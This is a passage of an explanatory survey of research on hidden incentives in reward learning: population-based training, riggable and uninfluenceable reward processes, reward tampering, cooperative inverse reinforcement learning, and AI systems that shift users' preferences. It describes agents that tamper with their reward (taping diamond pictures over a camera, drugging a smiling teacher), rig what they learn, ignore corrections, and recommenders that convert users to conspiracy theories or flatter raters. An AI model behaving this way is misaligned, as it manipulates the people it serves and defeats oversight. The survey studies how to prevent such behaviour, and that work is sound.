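Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments, each with only one of the two possible causes. In the first, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that adjusts the policy by gradient steps to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. This fits the payoffs, since T steps of cooperation earn T/2 − 1 more than T steps of defection that start from the same previous move. Cooperation therefore earns 1/2 less than defection over one step, the same over two and more over three or more.

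The second control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, and again counted only the present reward. The agent took the action with the higher estimate, except that it acted at random 10% of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would average 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. The estimates can then stay close. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, and some agents still did so in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

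This second failure appeared only when the experimenters started the agent as if it had just cooperated and gave it an artificial memory of a defection that went badly. Otherwise it always learned to defect. Even so, the control shows that adding an outer loop is only one way to reveal a hidden incentive. Setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee a short-sighted agent if the agent's past behaviour affects the data it learns from.

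### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, **context swapping**, prevents a learner from collecting the later benefits of its own actions. Several learners train in parallel, each in a copy of the same environment, and after every step they all move to another copy. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's score comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

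In the game, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next. Cooperation therefore lowers a learner's own score and raises a rival's. Because PBT ranks learners against each other, selection now works against cooperation, which it previously favoured.

Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and it prevented Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation in every run. It was less effective with the smallest population (10 learners) and the shortest interval (one step), where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time even though there were plenty of copies to rotate through.

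### A simulated recommender

Both tests are toy problems, simple enough that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. Krueger and colleagues also built a more elaborate one, a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the software chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article raises that type of user's interest in similar ones. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

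The software was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Each of 20 learners had its own copy of the site, and every 10 steps PBT copied the most accurate learners over the least accurate. The experimenters ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using the same random seeds for each pair. PBT produced accurate predictions sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

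More accurate software might change users more simply because it is better at choosing what to show them, so the researchers compared the two methods at equal accuracy. PBT changed users less than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. The researchers take this as a sign that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

This is moderate evidence that the effect can occur outside the simplest tests, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real site. The simulated users are built to change with or without PBT, so the experiment tests only whether PBT makes them change more. The result also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each type of user, and on setting a higher rate of change for loyalty than for interests.

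Context swapping failed here because the copies of the site diverged. The best article for a given user in one copy was no longer the best in another, so a learner moved between copies could not rely on what it had learned. Swapping mainly slowed learning without PBT, and made no clear difference to the amount of change with it. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this kind of environment. It would probably suit a real video site even less, because the copies would have to be groups of people who differ from the start and may influence one another.

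### Errors in the signal to the outer loop

PBT needs only scores, but an outer loop that follows the meta-gradient also has to estimate how its changes affect the trained policy. This estimate can be wrong even when the outer criterion is right. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that the usual estimates are biased, meaning they are wrong on average and not merely noisy.

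The inner loop's limited sample of experience is one source of bias, because it makes the updated policy land near the intended point rather than on it. Even if these errors average to zero in the policy's parameters, they can still bias the slope of the outer criterion. In the earlier two-action example, the slope is 0.25 when the policy's parameter is 0. Suppose the inner update should put the parameter at 0, but noise puts it at 2 or −2 with equal probability. The average parameter is still 0, but the slope at both points is only about 0.105, so the outer loop's estimate is less than half the true value. With noise of only 0.5 in either direction, the slope is about 0.235, and most of the error disappears.

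In that example the bias only slows the outer loop, but it can also reverse the loop's direction. Suppose the criterion has a slope of 1 up to a safe limit and a slope of −3 beyond it. If the intended policy lies just below the limit and noise pushes half the updates over it, the average slope is −1. The outer loop then reverses a change it should have continued.

Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on this first bias. The limit grows with the noise in the inner updates and falls with the square root of the amount of sampled experience, so quadrupling the data halves it. A second bias appears when the inner loop takes several steps, because changing an early step also alters the gradients at later ones. Calculating that effect requires second derivatives, which the standard software for computing derivatives estimates wrongly from sampled rewards. The error vanishes when the inner loop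 takes a single step and can compound as steps are added.

The proofs assume that the functions are smooth and that the basic gradient estimates are correct on average, so bias can enter even when each part of the system looks sound. Corrections for this bias reduced the error and improved rewards in experiments on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and eight Atari games. The Atari experiments used the method that Xu and colleagues had used to learn a discount factor. In a system that learns its own reward, the outer loop may settle where the estimated meta-gradient is zero but the true one is not.

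More data can't fix an outer loop that measures the right thing over too short a period. If the designers of the game against one's past had wanted the highest long-run reward, cooperation would have been the correct answer, but following a perfect gradient of the one-step reward would still have led to defection. Zheng and colleagues saw a related drop in performance when they judged learned rewards by a single episode instead of a lifetime.

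Lengthening the evaluation period also carries a risk, because it can reveal incentives that a shorter period hid. A video site that judges its software by a week of viewing may select cliffhangers that annoy people later. Judging it by a year of viewing favours any version that spends the first months making its audience easy to please. The owners would have to consider both risks when choosing the period, and check separately how the software raised its score.

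### When selection on a reward weakens

A criterion constrains a learned reward only while behaviour depends on that reward, even if the criterion is accurate and covers whole lifetimes. Evolution offers a way to study what happens when that dependence weakens. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulates creatures that inherit both a starting behaviour and a way of judging how well things are going. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) describes this design as two evolved neural networks, one that chooses actions and another that evaluates the results and trains the first. The evaluating network receives the creature's health and energy as inputs. Because these also determine which creatures reproduce and which die, useful goals were fairly easy to evolve.

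Populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with either alone. Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far past the original time limit. It eventually died out, but they connect its long survival to the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals first have to learn becomes inborn over generations.

An inherited goal could decay through the Baldwin effect. As long as young creatures must learn what to eat, one that inherits a taste for poison will probably die before it reproduces. Once good eating habits are inborn, a mutation in the evaluation network does its carrier much less harm, and such mutations can accumulate by chance. The damage would show when the environment changed and the creatures had to learn again from goals that selection had stopped maintaining. This is a prediction, and the extinction of one simulated population can't by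 itself establish that decayed goals were the cause.

A mismatch between an inherited goal and reproductive success does not prove that the goal has decayed. Batali and Grundy evolved agents in three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. In some cases the agents' evaluation systems became accurate enough to guide learning well but still systematically misrepresented the world. Many of these distortions helped, for example by exploiting regularities in the world or by making its important features easier to learn. A researcher could tell a helpful distortion from decay by giving new agents the inherited evaluation system without the inherited behaviour and testing how well they learn.

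The same test would be useful for engineered systems that carry a trained policy over from one round to the next. If the policy already performs well and barely changes, its score is weak evidence of the current reward function's quality. A flaw in the reward function might go unnoticed until someone trained a new policy on it from scratch.

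## Agents that learn their reward while acting on it

An agent can start out unsure of its reward and learn it from people while trying to score well in the same run. Each answer people give then affects how the agent will be scored, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to prefer some answers to others. The child who picked a career by choosing which parent to ask had a similar reason. Armstrong and colleagues formalise that example.

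### Rigging and influence

In the model, an agent acts and observes in turn for a fixed number of steps. Its history h is the full list of what it did and saw. A reward function R gives every complete history a score. A reward-learning process is any rule that assigns probabilities P(R | h) to the candidate reward functions once the history is complete. This definition is broad enough to cover both an agent that reads people's answers to a questionnaire and one that fills in the questionnaire itself.

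The agent doesn't know which environment μ it is in, so it starts from a prior ξ, which gives each possible environment a probability. Weighting the candidate reward functions by their probabilities gives the expected reward function:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R

An agent that ends with even odds between two reward functions, for example, scores its history by the average of the two.

A process is **unriggable** if the agent cannot shift this expectation by its choice of policy π. After any partial history hₘ, the sum over complete histories

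Σ_h P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) e(h)

must be the same for every π. If some policy changes it, the process is **riggable**.

A process is **uninfluenceable** if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each environment such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent can then decide how much to learn, but it can't change the facts it is learning about. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect the evidence to shift them in a particular direction.

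The expected reward function of an unriggable process is a martingale, a quantity whose average next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Since the sum above doesn't depend on the policy, it can also define e for an unfinished history. Suppose the agent now takes action a and sees observation o. Averaging over the possible observations gives the sum for a policy that begins with a, and this must equal the value before the action:

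Σ_o P(o | hₘa, ξ) e(hₘao) = e(hₘ)

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, illustrates this with a hidden coin that decides between two rewards. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain of one reward or the other, with even odds, while one that doesn't look stays at 50:50. The expectation is the same in both cases, and only the remaining uncertainty differs. But if the agent can turn the coin over, it can make heads certain, so the learning process is riggable.

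### The career example under three priors

A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The child receives a reward of 10 if the answer is banker and 1 if it is doctor, because banking is easier to succeed at. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Expected score from asking the mother | Expected score from asking the father | Property |
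|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on banker or doctor | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

With the first belief, the child can learn what both parents think by asking either of them, but with the third, the child simply picks the mother.

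The second belief gives the same expected scores as the first, but no fact about the world fixes the career. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker reward while this world is still possible, so banking would have to be right in it. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of the doctor reward, so doctoring would have to be right in the same world. Both can't be right, so the choice of parent settles the career in that world, even though the child can't tell in advance which choice leads where.

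This case doesn't require the parents' answers to be independent. A follow-up post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, points out that the process is unriggable whenever the two ways the parents can disagree are equally likely, and that new information easily upsets this balance. Suppose the child finds the father's diary and now gives him only a 20% chance of saying banker. Asking him is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, while asking the mother is still worth 5.5, so the child avoids asking the father. Strictly, if such a diary could turn up, the process was never unriggable, because the definition covers every partial history. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would have changed the child's expectations of both equally.

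### Reversing an unriggable process

Even an agent that can't shift its expected reward function may be able to defeat the purpose of learning its reward. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a game of chess in which a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black. If it plays white, it is supposed to get a reward of 1 when white wins and 0 otherwise. If it plays black, it is supposed to get 1 when white doesn't win and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides.

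The process is unriggable because each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap. But an agent that swaps gets the full reward for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Unriggability fixes only the overall probability of each reward function, so the agent can still change which function goes with which side of the board.

The two properties are nevertheless closely linked. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same probabilities of observations and the same expected reward function after every complete history. An agent would therefore behave the same way under either. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments. In the follow-up post's version of the career example, a ghost with a firm opinion possesses whichever parent the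 child asks. The child hears the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but the ghost's opinion now determines them.

The link offers limited protection, because the constructed process can involve rewards that nobody proposed. With independent parents and no ghost, one construction assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, or 14.5, to the world where both parents say banker. It assigns the reverse combination, worth −3.5, to the world where both say doctor, and the plain average of 5.5 to the two mixed worlds. A child who hears "banker" is equally likely to be in the first world or a mixed one, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10, the original banker reward. But neither parent wanted a career reward that subtracts points for doctoring. The chess process also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and an agent would cheat in the same way under it.

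### Accepting a loss under every candidate reward

Riggable processes can lead to choices that no candidate reward supports. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that the child now loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from the father. Compared with asking the father, asking her scores 9 instead of 10 under the banker reward, and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor reward. The child accepts losing a point under either reward so that it will be judged by the one that gives more points.

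Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process never takes such a loss. They also prove that for every riggable process, replacing the candidate rewards with others, while keeping the structure and all weighted averages intact, can make the optimal agent take one. So a riggable process may be harmless with its present rewards, but its structure doesn't prevent such losses.

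Past behaviour also gives the agent an incentive to influence which reward it learns. If the video site's software has already shown a million cliffhangers, it would score better if the reward turned out to favour them, so it might steer its surveys towards that result. Another post on the theory, *reward function learning the learning process*, lists indifference to past rewards among the benefits of an unriggable process. With such a process, nothing the agent does next changes the expected score for its past actions.

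### Counterfactual rewards and the gridworld experiments

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by changing what it refers to. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward written in an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward someone wrote there an hour ago can't affect that reward, but one that must maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time can write its own. Designers can instead tell the agent to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because its message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

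More generally, the designers pick a default policy π₀ and use the reward that the original process would have learned if the agent had followed it:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

On the video site, the default might be to show random videos and survey random visitors. The owners would score the software by the reward model those surveys would have produced, so it would gain nothing from surveying mostly tired late-night viewers. They would have to estimate that reward model, because most of those surveys never took place.

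Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with money next to the agent's starting square on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each move subtracts 0.1. The father stands one square away and the mother two. An agent that asks neither parent continues to treat the two rewards as equally likely. The researchers used Q-learning to train an ordinary agent and a counterfactual agent, 1,000 times for each setting. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as correct.

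| What the agent believes | Ordinary agent, by its own learned reward | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, with even odds on either answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

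In the first setting, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to walk over and ask her before the banker reward counts in full. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, which takes four fewer moves.

In the second case, the ordinary agent asks neither parent. Either answer would make it certain of the doctor reward, which is small, so it goes straight to the money while still giving the banker reward a probability of one half. It expects to earn half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. Judged by the answer the mother would have given, it earns nothing and loses 0.1 for the move.

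In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

Knowing that the parents agree is therefore not enough to make a process safe. In the one-question version the child had to ask somebody, but the grid lets the agent leave without asking, which makes the 50:50 default too generous. *learning and manipulating learning* describes a similar refusal in an AI that commits to a guard's answer once it is 99% sure the guard tells the truth. If the AI is already 98% sure and expects an answer that would be hard to act on, it does better to stop investigating.

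These runs confirm that a very simple learner shows the predicted behaviour. They are weak evidence for the counterfactual method itself, because the choice of default made the mother right by definition. If the default had been to walk to the father, he would have been right instead, and the same agent would have done badly by the mother's standard.

### Tampering in causal diagrams

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) reach related remedies in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* by drawing the agent's situation as a graph, called a causal influence diagram. The nodes are the agent's decisions, its rewards and the relevant parts of the world, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. A diagram can therefore rule out a motive for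 tampering but can't show that there is one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

In the main example, a user wants an agent to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

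One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward program, even though that program may change later. An agent that accounts for how a changed program would alter its own later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its current program will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the special squares. It passes the user while working and then collects diamonds as intended.

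Another remedy is to have the agent pursue a reward that its actions cannot change. Everitt and colleagues use "direct learning" to mean that the agent pursues the reward the user intends, which it never sees, and treats the user's actions as evidence of it. In their example, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user at once. A counterfactual agent instead works out how the user would have set the reward program if the agent had followed a safe default, such as walking to the user and staying there, and collects diamonds on that basis.

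In the diagrams, the only motive either of these agents has to affect the feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might interrogate the user by force. The result also depends on assumptions that can fail in practice, such as that the feedback does not itself change the world or reveal anything about how the world works apart from the reward. If other people could read an agent's reward program, the agent might gain by altering it to convince them it would cooperate.

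*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) discusses counterfactual rewards alongside three other ways researchers have tried to cut the same paths: freezing a learned model of a person's preferences, giving feedback on actions other than the one taken, and the context swapping that Krueger and colleagues tested.

Even an unriggable learning process would protect only the choice of reward function. In a comment on *learning and manipulating learning*, a reader describes a reward that counts how often the human teacher smiles. If the agent is certain of this reward from the start, the process is unriggable because nothing the agent does can change the probabilities it assigns to different reward functions, but it can still raise its score by drugging the teacher.

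Everitt and colleagues also analyse tampering with the information that reaches the reward program. In their example, an agent tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera lens, and the program counts them as real diamonds. They suggest scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the latest image, which works if the program can interpret those beliefs correctly. This would not solve the case of the drugged teacher, whose smiles are real. The agent's beliefs about the smiles would be accurate and its score would still rise, so the designers would have to give it a different reward.

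### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually by assuming that they act optimally or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a game for a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and robot's actions, and the parameters θ describe what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot's aim is always to serve the person, so if it watches someone make coffee every morning, it learns to bring them coffee rather than to get coffee for itself.

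Since θ is fixed before the first move, the robot has nothing to gain from steering what it learns, and a lot to gain from learning it accurately. (The idea also extends to preferences that change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a setting is uninfluenceable if they change in the same way under every policy as they would if the system did nothing.)

The person has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

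A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If they think only of their own two items, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below one half, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. With the best pair of strategies, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5.

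The same effect appeared in a navigation task where a simulated person steered a robot around a grid before the robot acted alone. When the person wasn't trying to teach, they steered straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A person who was teaching also visited other good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions for each setting, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations.

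The best pair of strategies depends on the person and the robot coordinating perfectly beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to do this. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to compute solutions with exponentially less computation, which also let them drop another assumption, that the person is rational. The robot still needs some model of how the person behaves. In the navigation task, it did best when it assumed that the person was moderately rational. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and couldn't tell many of the possible rewards apart when it assumed perfect behaviour.

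### A wrong rule, faithfully learned

The main objection to this approach is that its guarantees depend on the agent's prior and on the rule that links feedback to reward, either of which may be wrong.

Suppose the video site's software starts with even odds on whether visitors value angry videos or regret them. Its designers assume that 80% of visitors finish a video of a kind they value and 20% finish one they regret, so each finish multiplies the odds in favour of "value" by four and each failure to finish divides them by four. In fact visitors regret angry videos, but 80% of them finish anyway. After ten visitors, eight of whom finish, the odds are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer, and more visitors will raise them further.

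This process is uninfluenceable because the software can't change what visitors value. Under the software's own probabilities, the expected reward is a martingale. But the process quickly settles on the opposite of what the owners wanted, and someone who knew how people watch videos could have predicted the direction of this error before the first visitor arrived.

An agent can't find this kind of mistake by collecting more data, because the data fit the wrong explanation perfectly well. Everitt and colleagues point out more generally that a direct-learning agent never observes the intended reward. It therefore can't check the rule against that reward, and the designers have to supply the rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving it from the assumption that people act more or less rationally towards their goals. Everitt and colleagues reply that such a rule does not describe feedback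 that the agent has tampered with. Counterfactual agents do better because they can learn by observation how people revise the reward program, provided that people would revise it in the same way under the default policy. However, such an agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy.

How much damage a wrong rule does depends on how it is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) assumes that all the standard models of human behaviour are mistaken, and works out how far a person can depart from each before the inferred reward becomes faulty. A sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), defines an assumed model as robust to a person's real behaviour if every learner that relies on it is guaranteed to infer a reward within a chosen distance ε of the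 true one. The rule about finishing videos fails this test badly because it reverses the person's preference.

The list of candidate rewards can also be wrong. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the robot knows the formula for the person's reward except for the parameter θ. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) drops this assumption because the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors and should accept human redirection anyway. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a faulty rule may instead judge a correction uninformative and carry on.

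People would normally fix such errors by changing the rule once they noticed them. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent may be able to influence the modifications. Uninfluenceable learning therefore requires designers to decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some "almost unriggable" process might be easier to specify and change.

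Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns its reward in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though nobody will change the learning process, so it has no incentive to prevent a change. If the video site's software wrongly learned that visitors value angry videos, it would not resist the owners replacing its learning rule or freezing the reward at its current setting, but the owners would still have to notice the mistake themselves.

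## When the AI changes the people who supply the reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed, but people change their minds, and a system they use every day can be one of the causes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, and it is unclear which request the assistant should follow. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice then ends up eating badly but sincerely happy with her assistant.

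The assistant has changed what Alice wants. It has not rigged what it learns about her, because its picture of her present wishes is accurate. Comparing its objective with what she wants today will therefore reveal no value drift. The drift shows up only when the objective is compared with what she wanted earlier, and it isn't obvious that her earlier wishes should take priority.

### A reward function for every state of mind

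The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a **Dynamic Reward MDP** (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states θ of the person, which cover anything that affects their judgement of the system, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
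- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state

The system's actions can change the person as well as the world. Each of the person's possible selves can score any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state of mind. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what a friend should let them do when drunk.

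A policy is best by θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the horizon, the H steps that the system plans for. Sometimes one policy is best by every θ the person could reach, so nobody has to choose which θ to use. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is **normatively ambiguous**.

If designers treat the person's state of mind as one more fact about the world, they get a single reward function, but the ambiguity remains because they must still decide whose opinion that function should contain for each event. Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP once somebody has made that decision, but their proof doesn't show how to make it.

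### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state of mind for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. In each state, Bob scores the actions as follows.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
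| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The best policy by natural Bob's scores never shows Bob conspiracy theories, even if he has come to believe in them, while the best policy by influenced Bob's scores always shows them. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count clicks or other engagement as they happen, so they score each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. If Bob starts in his natural state, doing nothing earns 10H over H steps. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at first and +100 at each later step, once his preferences have changed, for a total of 100(H − 1) − 100. That total is 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten, compared with 20, 30 and 100 for doing nothing. At any horizon above 2, a system that maximises the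 sum of these scores will therefore convert Bob to conspiracy theories.

A defender of this objective might say that Bob is better off converted if the numbers are right. This argument requires the scores of different selves to share a common scale. Philosophers dispute that they do, and methods for learning rewards don't establish it. The defender might add that if natural Bob minded being converted, he would give conversion a worse score the longer it lasted. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other forever.

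The paper's second example has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but when energised she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would be glad if it nudged Diana. No rule based only on the rewards and how they change can do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical. This is the paper's strongest evidence against solving the problem with a better formula, since the model leaves out the information that distinguishes Bob from Diana.

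### Lock-in and the eight objectives

One response is to score everything by the preferences people had at the start, so that the system gains nothing by making people easier to please. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one. If he loses interest by chance, the system shows him more conspiracy theories to bring him back, whatever he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this **reward lock-in**. They give the more everyday example of a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a patient who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. Asking people again later may not help, because Bob, once influenced, would say he wants to stay as he is.

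A cooking game shows both kinds of failure. A person and a robot make soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do, either putting onions in pots or serving the soup. At first the person enjoys only serving. Each soup needs three onions, so someone who likes handling onions gets more enjoyment from each soup than someone who likes serving. A robot that maximises enjoyment as it happens could therefore block the plates until the person gives up on serving and learns to like handling onions. A robot that maximises how well the person's initial preferences are satisfied has a reason to stop them from ever putting an onion in a pot, because they could come to like it.

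An AI assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can even act against the preferences they have later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 per step. An assistant that serves his original ambition still keeps him writing.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and find a fault in each.

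| Objective | Whose preferences count | Result for Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him if H is above 2 | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him even if H is 1 | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him as he started | Locks in early mistakes and may cause lasting unhappiness |
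| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone unless he is already converted | Limits what the system can do, and still allows clickbait |
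| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and pursuing the chosen preferences can still move the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

The usual form of RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because people rate a chatbot's response after reading it. If flattery or a confident tone has won them over by then, they give the response a higher rating.

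ParetoUD is the paper's own cautious proposal. The UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires the expected total under policy π to be at least as high as under doing nothing, by every reachable θ:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ

The system can still influence people, but only if none of their possible selves would rather it had done nothing. Tired Diana would, so the system doesn't nudge her. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one self without making things worse for another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

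These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. The paper also assumes that designers already know all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change. In practice, designers would have to learn both, probably with many errors.

### Longer and shorter horizons

If conversion pays off only after three steps, designers might try to prevent it by making the system plan only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues find that this works for some kinds of influence and backfires for others. They say that an objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy for that objective makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would without the system, even if the change is only a side effect.

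A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, such as slowly teaching someone a difficult idea or slowly manipulating them. It also makes influence less attractive if it lowers reward at first and raises it later, as with Bob. The paper proves a general version for a person with two possible states of mind, when the system can move them irreversibly from one to the other and nothing happens by chance. If the best long-run average satisfaction is higher after the move than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the move once its horizon is long enough.

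By contrast, clickbait, like the cliffhangers on the video site, raises reward at first but lowers it later, so a longer horizon mostly removes the incentive to use it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

The incentive to influence people can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, continuing below zero. Influence earns less than doing nothing over five steps (4 against 5), more over six (10 against 6) and fifteen (19 against 15), and less again over sixteen (15 against 16), so a designer who tested this system only at horizons of 5 and 16 would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

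### Training on simulated approval

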